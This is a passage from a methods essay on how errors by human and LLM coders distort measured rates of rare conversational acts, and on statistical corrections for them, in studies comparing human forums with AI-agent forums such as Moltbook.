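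When an act is rare, a single case can move kappa from one agreement band to the next. Zhang and colleagues had a person code 55 Moltbook episodes to check the LLM coders. The person found four repairs, of which GPT-5.4 found three and Claude two. Because of that one-episode difference, GPT-5.4's kappa with the person was 0.85, which the paper calls near-perfect, and Claude's was 0.65, which it calls substantial.

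The size of the difference under study is a better guide to how much agreement is enough. Labels good enough to show that one forum has twenty times the repair rate of another may be far too poor to show a rate 1.2 times as high.

### Rare codes and Shaffer's rho

Kappa from a small test set can be almost meaningless for a rare act. In *Agonistic Image Generation* (2025), two researchers coded three interviews to check their codebook. Their kappa was 1.00 for "Challenge", which occurred once, and 0.00 for another code, which occurred three times. The study notes that these figures may be unreliable.

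Researchers usually code a test set, check that kappa is above a cut-off, and then treat the coding as reliable for all their data. Eagan, Rogers and colleagues (2017), in *Can We Rely on IRR?*, tested this procedure by simulation. They generated datasets of 10,000 items with labels from two simulated coders, drew random test sets, and looked at those with a kappa above 0.65. The table gives the share of these test sets that came from a dataset whose overall kappa was below 0.65.

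| Base rate | 80 items | 200 items | 800 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 36% | 20% |
| 10% | 18% | 12% | 6% |
| 50% | 10% | 6% | 3% |

The 2020 paper found the same kind of problem with F1, precision, recall and a stricter form of positive agreement, so choosing another statistic doesn't solve it. (The exact percentages depend on how many of the imaginary coders were poor to begin with.)

David Williamson Shaffer, a co-author of both papers, devised a test for this situation called Shaffer's rho. Suppose that two coders have a kappa of 0.80 on 100 messages and want to know whether it would be above 0.65 on the whole forum. A program generates many datasets that resemble theirs, including in how often the code occurs, but have an overall kappa below 0.65. It then draws 100 messages from each dataset and calculates kappa. Rho is the share of these samples with a kappa of at least 0.80.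 If rho is below 5%, the coders can conclude that their agreement on the whole forum is probably above 0.65. R Project's *Rho for Inter Rater Reliability* (2022) provides the procedure. Researchers also use it with nCoder, a tool in which they write a code as a set of search patterns and check the program's labels against their own.

With rho, researchers can also put extra positive cases in the test set, as long as the program samples the simulated datasets in the same way. This makes rho practical for rare acts, because people can code far fewer messages and still see enough examples.

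In *A Less Overconservative Method for Reliability Estimation for Cohen's Kappa*, He, Baker and colleagues object that Eagan and colleagues' criterion is too strict because, with a cut-off of 0.70, it counts a true kappa of 0.69 as a failure just like one of 0.30. They ask instead how often coders pass when their true kappa is well below the cut-off. With a true kappa of 0.60 and a cut-off of 0.70, coders passed 13.9% of the time with 60 messages and 3.2% with 200.

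This criticism is fair, and the question is more useful. But the simulated coders applied the label to about half of the items, so the reassuring sample sizes don't apply to rare acts. If an act occurs in 2% of messages, a random sample of 200 would contain only about four examples.

### Random and systematic disagreement

None of these statistics shows whether coders disagree mostly in one direction. On Reddit, GPT-5.4 and Claude disagreed on 136 episodes, and in 131 of them only GPT-5.4 found a repair. As a result, GPT-5.4 counted 237 repairs and Claude 111. If the disagreements had split evenly, 68 each way, both coders would have counted 174 repairs, but kappa would have been slightly lower, at 0.40 instead of 0.44.

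Given how often each coder said yes on Reddit, the highest kappa they could have reached was 0.48. Nearly all of their disagreement therefore comes from GPT-5.4 accepting more as a repair, rather than from erratic coding. On Moltbook, all nine disagreements went the same way.

Using simulated labels, Dennis Reidsma and Jean Carletta found in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008) that a classifier can learn well from data coded with low agreement if the coders' mistakes are random. Patterned mistakes can cause the classifier to make errors even when agreement is above 0.8, because it learns the pattern as if it were real.

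The same is true of comparisons between groups. Suppose two forums each have 1,000 replies to challenges, 100 of which are real concessions. On each forum, Coder A randomly misses 20 concessions and wrongly counts 20 other replies. Coder B finds every concession but also counts every reply that says "good point, but" and concedes nothing. There are 40 of these on the first forum and 10 on the second.

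| | Coder A | Coder B |
|---|---|---|
| Concession rate, first forum | 10% | 14% |
| Concession rate, second forum | 10% | 11% |
| Kappa with the true labels | 0.78 | 0.88 |

Coder B has the higher kappa but reports a difference that doesn't exist. Random errors don't always cancel out as well as Coder A's, and they can make a real difference harder to detect. But they affect both groups alike, so on average they won't make two identical groups look different. A systematic error follows some feature of the messages, such as polite wording, so it distorts the comparison whenever one group's messages have more of that feature.

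Hua and colleagues found such a pattern when they checked which replies their LLM coder had discarded as off-topic. Both human annotators thought many of these were on-topic, and nearly all of them came from Moltbook. A single kappa for both forums would have hidden this, so studies that compare groups should publish the four counts for each group separately.

### Disagreement as ambiguity

So far, disagreement has counted as error, but some messages have more than one reasonable reading. No amount of training would tell coders what Ben meant by his question about the bridge in the bus thread. Researchers including Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty (2015) and Barbara Plank (2022) argue that such disagreement is information about the message, which is lost when coders must settle on one label. On this view, a study could record that three of five coders saw a challenge.

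Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, accept this for studies of how people's perspectives differ, but reply that most projects need one answer per item, so the part of the judgment that coders share is what matters. Disagreement is also weak evidence of ambiguity until researchers have ruled out simpler causes. In one of the studies that Nakamura and colleagues recoded, a clearer codebook more than doubled alpha. Zhang and colleagues dropped the labels of one annotator, who had misread the task.

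Disagreement that persists among trained coders with a good codebook is more likely to be real ambiguity, and researchers can show how much their results depend on it. On Reddit, both LLM coders found a repair in 21% of episodes, and at least one did in 48%. On Moltbook, the figures are 1.5% and 2.4%. The size of the gap between the two sites is uncertain, but the repair rate is higher on Reddit however the ambiguous cases are counted.

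### When a model can replace a human coder

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed a test for whether researchers could use a model instead of hiring another person. Researchers can't determine this from a kappa between the model and a person. In the test, at least three people and the model label the same messages, usually 50 to 100. The researchers set one person aside and check, for each message, whether the model or that person agrees with more of the remaining people. A tie counts for both.

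This gives *ρ*ₘ, the share of messages on which the model did at least as well as the person, and *ρ*ₕ, the share on which the person did at least as well as the model. The researchers then use a t-test to check whether *ρ*ₘ is significantly greater than *ρ*ₕ − *ε*, where *ε* is an allowance for the model being cheaper. They repeat this for each person and correct for running several tests. The model passes if the corrected result is significant for at least half of the people.

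The suggested allowance is 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts. A model can therefore be somewhat worse than every expert and still pass the test. On nine of the paper's ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with the right prompt, but those models are now old.

Rare acts cause a more serious problem. Calderon and colleagues point out that a model that always gives the most common label can pass because it ties with people on most items. If people find a repair in 2% of episodes, a model that never finds one can score only about two percentage points below them, well within any of the allowances. They propose giving more weight to items with a rare label. But if a random sample of 100 episodes included two with repairs, those two would carry half the weight, and by their formula the sample would be equivalent to only about eight equally weighted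 episodes. Researchers would need to add many more episodes with repairs for the test to be informative.

The AltRA-Test, a newer version, doesn't require the same people to label every item. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's, and checks how alpha changes. By default, the model passes if it is statistically clear that disagreement (1 − *α*) rises by less than 10%. If the human alpha is 0.60, alpha with the model included must stay above 0.56. A model that never assigns a rare label would lower alpha, so it can't pass simply by tying with the human labelers.

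Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets. Even with each model's best prompt, only 95 of 201 combinations passed the test, and the result depended mainly on the task. On one dataset with known correct answers, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. The test becomes unreliable when people hardly agree, since a model answering at random can pass if human alpha is below 0.1. They therefore recommend a human alpha of at least 0.2. Like any test based on human labels, the test also can't detect a bias that the model and the people share.

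Calderon and colleagues advise testing each kind of material separately, so a comparison of agents and people needs one test per forum. Because each test allows some error, a model that passes both could still apply a code slightly too often on one forum and slightly too rarely on the other, which would distort the comparison.

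## How coding errors and strict thresholds change a measured difference

A coder's mistakes change a measured rate in a way that simple arithmetic can describe. Let *p* be the true rate, meaning the share of messages that really are challenges. The coder labels a share of these equal to its recall. Among the other messages, which make up 1 − *p* of the total, it wrongly labels a share equal to 1 − specificity, the false-alarm rate. The observed rate *q* is the sum of the two:

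*q* = recall × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula for language models that grade answers. It shows that the observed rate is too high when the true rate *p* is below a break-even point of (1 − specificity) / (2 − recall − specificity), and too low when *p* is above it. For a coder with a recall of 90% and a specificity of 70%, the break-even point is 75%. For the coder in the table of 1,000 replies, with a recall of 60% and a specificity of 97.8%, it is about 5%. That is why this coder's observed rate was 8% when the true rate was 10%, and 2.8% when the true rate was 1%.

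### Equal errors in both groups

The formula can be rearranged as *q* = *J* × *p* + (1 − specificity), where *J* is recall + specificity − 1. Statisticians call this quantity Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect coder and 0 for one that guesses. If the coder has the same recall and specificity in two groups, the last term cancels when we subtract one observed rate from the other:

*q*₁ − *q*₂ = *J* × (*p*₁ − *p*₂)

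Equal error rates in both groups therefore shrink the measured difference between them. For the coder above, *J* is 0.58, so a true gap of 9 percentage points (10% against 1%) becomes 5.2 points (8% against 2.8%). The ratio shrinks more, from 10 to 2.9. More accurate coders shrink it less, but still noticeably. In an example from *A New Method for Assessing How Sensitivity and Specificity of Linkage Studies*, a recall of 90% and a specificity of 95% reduce the ratio between true rates of 10% and 5% from 2 to 1.46.

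Epidemiologists call such errors non-differential. EFSA's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* notes that they usually, though not always, bias a result towards no effect. If a researcher finds a large difference despite these errors, the true difference is probably even larger.

Precision also depends on the base rate, so it can differ between two groups even when the error rates are equal. Zhang and colleagues estimate their challenge cues' precision at 0.66 on Reddit and 0.22 on Moltbook. Those figures alone don't establish that the error rates differ, because real challenges may be rarer on Moltbook.

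### Errors that differ between groups

Differential error can create a difference where there is none. Suppose people and agents both truly challenge in 10% of messages. The coder's specificity is 98% for both groups, but its recall is 80% on human text and only 50% on agent text, perhaps because agents object more politely. The observed rates are:

- Humans: 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 9.8%
- Agents: 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 6.8%

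People now appear to challenge 1.4 times as often as agents. Collecting more data doesn't correct this error. With 10,000 messages from each group, the margin of error on the gap is less than one percentage point, so the false gap of three points would look highly significant.

Differential error can also reverse a real difference. This time, people challenge in 20% of messages and agents in 10%. Recall is 60% for both, but specificity is 99% on human text and 90% on agent text:

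- Humans: 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.01 × 0.80 = 12.8%
- Agents: 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 15.0%

False alarms account for 9 of the agents' 15 percentage points. If specificity on agent text were 92.4% instead, both groups would have an observed rate of 12.8%, and the real difference between them would not appear in the results.

For a rare act, a small difference in specificity can matter more than a large difference in recall. If two groups have the same true rate *p*, a difference in recall is multiplied by *p* in the observed gap, while a difference in specificity is multiplied by 1 − *p*. At a true rate of 10%, a 10-point difference in recall creates a gap of 1 point, but a 10-point difference in specificity creates a gap of 9 points. With a cue list, a difference in message length alone could produce a difference in specificity, because every extra sentence is another chance for an accidental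 match.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such distortions in real data. Language models judged whether two smaller models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, had reasoned their way to the right answer on multiple-choice questions. An answer key supplied the truth. With Mistral Large as the judge, the results were:

| Subject | True accuracy (Gemma, Qwen) | Judged accuracy (Gemma, Qwen) | True gap | Judged gap |
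|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 73.8%, 73.5% | 77.6%, 82.2% | +0.3 | −4.6 |
| Biology | 76.6%, 71.8% | 69.9%, 82.6% | +4.8 | −12.7 |
| Law | 33.4%, 30.8% | 72.3%, 69.8% | +2.6 | +2.5 |

The reversal in biology came mainly from unequal recall, since the judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. In law, the judge's estimates were more than double both models' true accuracies, yet the gap between them was almost exactly right, which Fiedler attributes to luck. The judge also accepted well over half of the wrong answers in biology, a far higher false-alarm rate than a usable discourse coder would have. These cases show that reversals happen outside invented examples, but they don't show how common reversals are when models code challenges.

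Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *Large Language Model Hacking*. They repeated 37 text-labelling tasks from published social science with 18 language models, and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos are further to the right than another's. Compared with the conclusions from the original labels, the strongest models' labels led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and the small models' labels for about half. Missed differences were more common than false ones, as we would expect if errors mostly shrink differences. The risk of a wrong conclusion was lower for large effects, but did not correlate with how well human annotators agreed on the task. The models are now old, so the percentages are probably too high for current ones.

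*Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) reviewed studies that used trained classifiers on text and found that almost none of these studies discussed or corrected the bias from wrong labels.

### What conservative thresholds preserve

Many researchers try to avoid false alarms by using a conservative threshold. If specificity reaches 100%, the second term of the formula disappears and the observed rate is recall × *p*. The ratio of two observed rates is then

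*q*₁ / *q*₂ = (recall₁ / recall₂) × (*p*₁ / *p*₂)

When recall is equal in both groups and there are no false positives, the observed ratio equals the true ratio, however low the recall, but the absolute gap shrinks in proportion to recall. Cappelleri and Chambers illustrate this in *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* (2021) with an imaginary drug trial in which 80% of treated patients and 40% of the others improve. If the questionnaire never counts an unimproved patient as improved, the measured ratio is 2 whether it detects all the improvements or half of them, but detecting only half reduces the gap from 40 percentage points to 20.

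When acts are rare, specificity has to be very close to 100% for the measured ratio to be close to the true ratio. The table shows the ratio a coder would measure if its recall were 50% in both groups and the true ratio were 2.

| True rates | Specificity 100% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | 2.00 | 1.98 | 1.83 | 1.47 |
| 2% and 1% | 2.00 | 1.83 | 1.33 | 1.08 |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1.05 | 1.01 |

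Even a specificity of 99% erases most of the difference in the second row and nearly all of it in the third. The same problem occurs in medical research. In simulations for *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19*, tests with perfect specificity and equal recall distorted the estimated effect by at most 3%. With a specificity of 99%, the distortion was between 8% and 38%.

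Equal recall is harder to guarantee, and a strict rule can make it less likely. Such a rule is conservative about individual messages, but it can exaggerate the difference between groups. For example, people and agents might challenge equally often, and a loose rule might find 90% of people's challenges and 80% of agents'. A strict rule that requires a phrase such as "that's wrong" might find only 60% and 30%, because agents use such phrases less. If neither rule produces false alarms, the measured ratio of people's challenge rate to agents' is 1.1 under the loose rule and 2 under the strict one.

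### What a count of zero allows

Strict rules sometimes find nothing at all. If an act has an observed rate of *q* and messages are independent, the chance of finding none in *n* messages is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *q* is about 3/*n*, so after a count of zero we can be 95% confident that the observed rate would be no higher than 3/*n* in the long run. This is the rule of three. To get from there to the true rate, we divide by recall:

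*p* ≤ 3 / (recall × *n*)

False alarms need no adjustment here, because a coder that labelled nothing made none.

Zhang and colleagues found no direct repairs in 1,005 Moltbook episodes, which puts an upper limit of 0.3% on the rate of such repairs. Correcting for the 48% recall they measured for their repair cues raises the limit to 0.6%. But they measured that recall on a sample from both platforms, and it may be lower for agents. When GPT-5.4 reread follow-ups that the cues had left unlabelled, it found repairs in 73% of those from Moltbook and 45% of those from Reddit. If recall on agent text were only 10%, the limit would be 3%, about the rate of direct repairs that the cues detected on Reddit. The limits are also slightly too low because episodes in the same thread or by the same author aren't independent.

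The count of zero isn't quite certain, because the test of different time windows found one direct repair in a Moltbook community. But one case raises the upper limit only from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and the uncertainty about recall is much larger than that.

A count of zero is uninformative if the coder could not have detected the act. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an automated check on an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand. The check flagged none of 100 conversations, though human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. The language model that scored the conversations often recorded such problems, and in a larger set of 220 it wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125. But the check did not use these notes and flagged only technical failures, such as the agent not answering. Its recall for these defects was therefore zero by design, so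 dividing the count by recall cannot give an upper limit on how common they were.

Researchers should therefore test a coder on real examples from the group in which it found nothing. If there are too few, they could write some in that group's style, although a coder may do better on invented examples than on real ones.

### Small error rates and "at least one"

When a study counts threads with at least one challenge, false alarms accumulate with thread length, just as real challenges do. If 2% of replies without a challenge are wrongly coded as challenges, and these errors are independent, a thread of *n* replies with no real challenge has a 1 − 0.98ⁿ chance of being counted. That chance is 6% for 3 replies, 18% for 10 and 33% for 20.

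Misses matter less in long threads, because the coder needs to find only one of the challenges. A coder with 60% recall detects a single challenge 60% of the time, but detects at least one of three challenges 94% of the time. Longer threads also give the coder more chances to raise a false alarm.

This is a concern for the gossip study by Hua and colleagues, in which threads with at least one usable reply averaged 12.5 usable replies on PTT and 3.9 on Moltbook. If nobody on either forum challenged anyone, a coder that wrongly flagged 2% of replies as challenges would still find a challenge in about 22% of PTT threads and 8% of Moltbook threads. If it wrongly flagged 8% of replies, those figures would be roughly 65% and 28%, not far from the 65.1% and 21.3% that the study reports.

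Thread-level figures alone can't rule out this explanation, but the rates per reply can. If the coder's false alarms were responsible, replies on both forums would have the same challenge rate of 8%. The rate on PTT is around 26%, and at each early position in the thread it is three to four times the rate on Moltbook. Restricting the comparison to threads with at least three usable replies narrows the thread-level gap slightly, to 65.5% on PTT against 27.8% on Moltbook. A much higher false-alarm rate on PTT than on Moltbook could still produce this pattern, so the comparison depends on the coder's specificity being similar in Mandarin and English.

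### Follow-up rates when some challenges are false

False alarms also affect rates that have detected challenges as their denominator. Let *π* be precision, the share of detected challenges that are real. Let *a* be the follow-up rate after these real challenges and *b* the follow-up rate after the false ones. The observed follow-up rate *F* is a mixture:

*F* = *π* × *a* + (1 − *π*) × *b*

Solving for the rate we want gives

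*a* = (*F* − (1 − *π*) × *b*) / *π*

We usually don't know *b*, but it must be between 0 and 1. Setting it to 1 gives the lowest possible value of *a*, and setting it to 0 gives the highest:

- Lower bound: (*F* − (1 − *π*)) / *π*, or 0 if this is negative
- Upper bound: *F* / *π*, or 1 if this is greater than 1

These bounds apply a result from Joel Horowitz and Charles Manski (1995), who showed that we can bound an average even when part of the data is contaminated, provided that we can put an upper limit on the size of that part (*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, 2020). *Skip sequencing* (2008) applies the same mixture model to mistaken survey answers.

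Suppose that 40% of the detected challenges on one forum have a follow-up and that precision is 80%. The true rate, meaning the rate among real challenges, is then between 25% and 50%, depending on how many of the false challenges had a follow-up. On a second forum, the observed rate is 10% and precision is 50%, so the true rate is between 0% and 20%. The ranges don't overlap, so the true rates differ by at least 5 percentage points. If precision on the second forum were 30%, its upper bound would be 33%, and we could no longer be sure that the forums differ. When the observed rate is low, the upper bound can stay low even with poor precision. For example, an observed rate of 1% with a precision of 25% allows a true rate of at most 4%.

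Zhang and colleagues use only the upper bound, dividing each platform's rate by its precision. This assumes that nobody follows up a false challenge, which is unlikely on Reddit. When they looked at ordinary replies in similar places in Reddit threads, the person being answered returned after 37% of them, compared with 44% for detected challenges. If people respond to false challenges much as they do to other replies, the observed rate is a better estimate than the upper bound. In the example with 40% observed and 80% precision, a follow-up rate of 35% after false challenges would mean a rate of 41% after real ones.

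Even with better precision, we don't know what happened after the challenges that the coder missed. A blunt "that's wrong" is easy to detect and may also be more likely to provoke an answer. If so, the follow-up rate would be higher for detected challenges than for all challenges.

### Two tests with stricter and looser labels

Without human labels for each group, researchers can at least check whether a result holds when they change the threshold. Zhang and colleagues repeated their analysis with the strict cue list, which leaves out the most ambiguous cues.

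| | Reddit, full list | Reddit, strict list | Moltbook, full list | Moltbook, strict list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detected challenges | 724,664 | 237,949 | 1,006 | 231 |
| Follow-up rate | 40.3% | 43.9% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Challenged author returns | 40.9% | 44.5% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Repair rate | 3.8% | 2.4% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

(These follow-up and repair rates differ from the headline ones, so the test evidently calculates them in another way.)

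The gap in follow-ups grows from 39 to 42 percentage points, which is good evidence that the ambiguous cues didn't create it. The evidence on repair is weaker because the gap there narrows from 3.5 points to 2.4. Also, by the rule of three, zero repairs in 231 episodes is compatible with a detected rate of up to 1.3%, about half of Reddit's.

Switching to the strict list changes the number of detected challenges more than it changes the results for what happens after them. Moltbook loses a larger share of its detected challenges than Reddit does, so its challenge rate relative to Reddit's falls by 30%. A study of how often agents challenge would have to report the results from both lists. Comparing the lists also can't reveal challenges that both miss.

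With two coders, researchers can vary the threshold by keeping either the labels that both assign (the intersection) or the labels that at least one assigns (the union). The two rules give quite different results if each coder has a recall of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and their errors are independent. The last two columns of the table assume true rates of 20% and 10%.

| | Recall | Specificity | Measured gap | Measured ratio |
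|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coder | 80% | 95% | 7.5 points | 1.60 |
| Intersection | 64% | 99.75% | 6.4 points | 1.96 |
| Union | 96% | 90.25% | 8.6 points | 1.47 |

The intersection comes closer to the true ratio of 2, and the union comes closer to the true gap of 10 points. A study that reports only the ratio or only the gap could therefore make its results seem more or less sensitive to the choice between intersection and union than they are.

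El Kandoussi (2026), in *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, tried both rules on 13,786 messages from group chats between language models, most of them about planning a food delivery app. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 coded behaviours such as agreeing with a named agent, assigning tasks and commenting on the conversation. In the main analysis, which uses the intersection, agents in mixed groups behaved less alike than agents in groups made up of copies of one model. Average similarity was 0.56 in mixed groups and 0.85 in the others, where 1 means that two agents' behaviours are in the same proportions. Showing the agents one another's real model names raised similarity in mixed groups to 0.77.

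Both differences remained statistically significant when a label from either coder was enough, so the findings don't depend on requiring both coders to agree. The p-values don't show whether the differences changed in size. All the participants were language models, so the test also doesn't show whether either rule would work the same way for people and agents.

A human coder found an error that the intersection had not removed. One label was for messages responding to a particular agent's failure, but the LLM coders also gave it to messages that only addressed everyone in the group by name. El Kandoussi had to filter these out with a separate rule.

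## Correcting estimates with a human-coded sample

El Kandoussi's human coder found a mistake that both LLM coders had made. Human labels can also correct a measured rate. A few hundred are enough if researchers choose the messages at random and can trust the human coders.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The error formula gives the observed rate when we know the true rate, recall and specificity. In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen rearranged it to correct rates from disease screening, and Lee and colleagues recommend the same correction for language models that grade answers:

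true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Suppose an LLM coder labels 10,000 replies on a human forum and 10,000 on an agent forum. It flags 13.5% of the human replies and 8% of the agent replies as challenges. Human coders then code 400 random replies from each forum.

| | Real challenges | Of these, flagged | Other replies | Of these, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
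| Human forum | 50 | 40 | 350 | 14 |
| Agent forum | 50 | 25 | 350 | 7 |

On the human forum, recall is 80% and specificity is 96%, so the corrected rate is 0.095 / 0.76 = 12.5%. On the agent forum, recall is 50% and specificity is 98%, so the corrected rate is 0.06 / 0.48, which is also 12.5%. The two groups challenge equally often, so the coder's errors caused the entire measured gap.

If the researchers had coded only the human replies and used those error rates for both forums, the agents' corrected rate would have been 0.04 / 0.76 = 5.3%. People would then seem to challenge 2.4 times as often as agents, compared with 1.7 times before the correction. With shared error rates, the correction divides the observed gap by *J* (recall + specificity − 1), so it widens any gap, real or not, and can never reverse one that is in the wrong direction.

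Fiedler found this in the biology questions, where the judge had wrongly put Gemma 12.7 points below Qwen. Correcting both models with shared error rates put Gemma 33 points lower, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from 64 points lower to 53 points higher because the judge's *J* on Gemma's answers was only 0.09. Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each group and a confidence interval for the difference in *J*. This check can still miss the problem. In mathematics, that interval included zero, but the shared correction still produced a significant difference between two models that were practically tied.

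The formula also fails for rare acts. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different peer reviews were similar. Its specificity was 96.8% on 164 pairs with known answers, so it would flag 3.2% of pairs even if none were similar. When the observed rate is below 3.2%, the formula gives a negative rate, which the study sets to zero. The correction assumes that the error rates stay the same across all 65,704 pairs. The formula also cannot recover anything from a count of zero, like the one in the coffee-ordering study by Zhang and colleagues.

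### Three methods that correct the estimate directly

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that doesn't need recall or specificity. On the agent forum, the LLM flagged 8% of all replies. In the random sample of 400, it flagged 32 and people found 50 challenges, so it undercounted by 18 in 400, or 4.5 percentage points. Adding this to 8% gives a corrected estimate of 12.5%.

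The method makes no assumption about how good the LLM is, because we estimate its average error from the random sample. It does assume that the sample represents the material under study and that the human labels are right. A better LLM makes the estimate more precise. Here the LLM narrows the margin of error only slightly, from ±3.2 points with the 400 human labels alone to ±2.8. The estimated gap between the two forums is zero, with a margin of ±3.7 points, so 400 labels per forum are too few to rule out a difference of three points. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with an R package for planning sample sizes.

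A poor LLM can make the estimate less precise than human labels alone. Later versions of the method therefore multiply the LLM's labels by a weight, *λ*. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the formula:

estimate = *λ* × (LLM's rate in the uncoded messages) + average of (human label − *λ* × LLM label) in the coded sample

The estimate is unbiased for any fixed *λ*. At *λ* = 0 it uses only the human labels, so with a well-chosen *λ* it is at least as precise as an estimate from those labels alone. It also works better than Rogan–Gladen when the coder is weak, because the best *λ* approaches zero as *J* does, whereas Rogan–Gladen divides by *J*.

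Researchers often want to compare agents and people while holding other things constant, such as thread length or topic. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, designed a method for this called design-based supervised learning:

1. An LLM labels every message.
2. Researchers draw a random sample for experts to code. They know each message's chance of selection, *π*, and no message has a chance of zero.
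3. A statistical model learns from the coded messages to predict the expert's label from the LLM's label and other information. It never predicts a message that it learned from.
4. Every message gets a corrected value. For an uncoded message, this is the prediction. For a coded message, it is the prediction + (expert label − prediction) / *π*.
5. The corrected values replace the labels in an ordinary regression.

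If experts code 4% of the messages, each coded message represents 25. If the LLM predicts 0.1 for a message and the expert codes it as a challenge (1), its corrected value is 0.1 + 0.9 / 0.04 = 22.6. That value is meaningless for a single message, but the errors average out across messages, however biased the LLM is. The method requires the whole collection to be available before sampling, and it relies on accurate expert labels.

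Egami and colleagues tested the correction on 17 labelling tasks with 100 expert labels each. In one task, detecting misinformation, the LLM was right 78% of the time. The misinformation rate estimated from its uncorrected labels was off by 9 percentage points, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true rate in fewer than 1% of trials. After correction, the estimate had almost no bias, and the intervals contained the true rate in 96% of trials. The typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 using the expert labels alone.

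Both methods can use a simple random sample. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues, 2024) presents confidence-driven inference, in which people code more of the messages that the LLM has probably mislabelled. After labelling a message, the LLM gives the probability that its label is correct. As people code the first batches, the method trains a second model to predict the LLM's errors from its stated confidence. Messages with a larger predicted error then have a higher chance of being selected for human coding. The estimate divides each correction by its message's chance of selection, as Egami and colleagues do, and also uses the weight *λ*. In tests on politeness, stance and media bias, the method needed over 25% fewer human labels for the same precision.

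Misleading confidence scores can make the estimate less precise, but they don't bias it, because the researchers still know each message's chance of being selected. If an LLM is confidently wrong about polite objections from agents, human coders will rarely see those messages, and each one they do see will carry a very large weight. A partial remedy is to mix in some uniform random sampling, as Baumann and colleagues did when testing the method.

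### The study by Baumann and colleagues

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann and colleagues tested LLM labels with and without correction. They used 18 models on 37 tasks from 21 datasets, with at least five prompts per task, and collected 13 million labels. Each of their 2,361 hypotheses compares how common a label is in two groups of texts. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the LLM labels gave a different result from the original labels, either on whether the groups differed significantly or on the direction of the difference.

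The error rate of about 31% for the strongest models is an average over two kinds of hypothesis. GPT-4o's labels produced a difference 26% of the time when the original labels showed none. When the original labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. Random labels would have had an error rate of about 53%. The error rate varied by task, from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some tasks on ideology and framing. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated size of the difference was off by 40% on average.

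Prompt wording had little systematic effect. In a regression predicting wrong conclusions, the prompt's level of detail and whether it included examples accounted for only about 0.1% of the explained variance, compared with 21% for the task and 8% for labelling accuracy. Yet when Baumann and colleagues searched all the models and prompts, they found that for 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination produced a false one. Both results can hold because no style of prompt is reliably better, but a researcher who tries enough combinations will usually find one that gives the desired answer.

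Baumann and colleagues found no correlation between human agreement and risk, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they had first removed texts on which annotators disagreed. Most tasks with a known Krippendorff's alpha then had a value of 1.0, so agreement varied little across tasks and a correlation with risk would have been hard to detect. Nakamura and colleagues found that language models disagree most on the kind of text that was removed.

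Baumann and colleagues then tried 21 ways of using between 25 and 1,000 human labels. Combining human and LLM labels without a correction left the false positive rate at 30% to 38%. Confidence-driven inference lowered it to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels, and design-based supervised learning also lowered it considerably. But the corrections raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Using 1,000 human labels and no LLM gave the lowest overall risk, about 20%.

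Many of the misses were probably unavoidable. The original conclusions came from whole datasets, some with nearly 10,000 texts, and 100 labels aren't enough to detect every difference that 10,000 can. Analyses using uncorrected LLM labels detect more of these differences because they don't account for uncertainty about the LLM's errors, but they also produce many false positives for the same reason.

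### Replies and newer models

In a blog post called *Language Model Hacking*, Dallas Card accepts that the choice of model can change results a great deal but questions some of the details. The human labels may be wrong, and a strong model may be more reliable than the crowd workers it is judged against. Many of the hypotheses also compare texts that do and don't contain some word, or long texts with short ones, and these features can affect the LLM's labels directly. Few researchers would test such hypotheses, so the average risk may not apply to ordinary studies. But a comparison of agents and people has the same problem, because their messages differ in length, vocabulary and politeness, so the hypotheses may be more realistic for this purpose.

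Card was also surprised that design-based supervised learning did worse than the same number of human labels alone, since in theory it should usually do better. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, found the same problem with newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemma 4. They used three sets of political texts that people had already labelled in full. One set was tweets by members of Congress, and human coders had found the Republicans' tweets slightly less uncivil. With all ten combinations of model and prompt, the Republicans' tweets came out as more uncivil, and the difference was statistically significant in eight.

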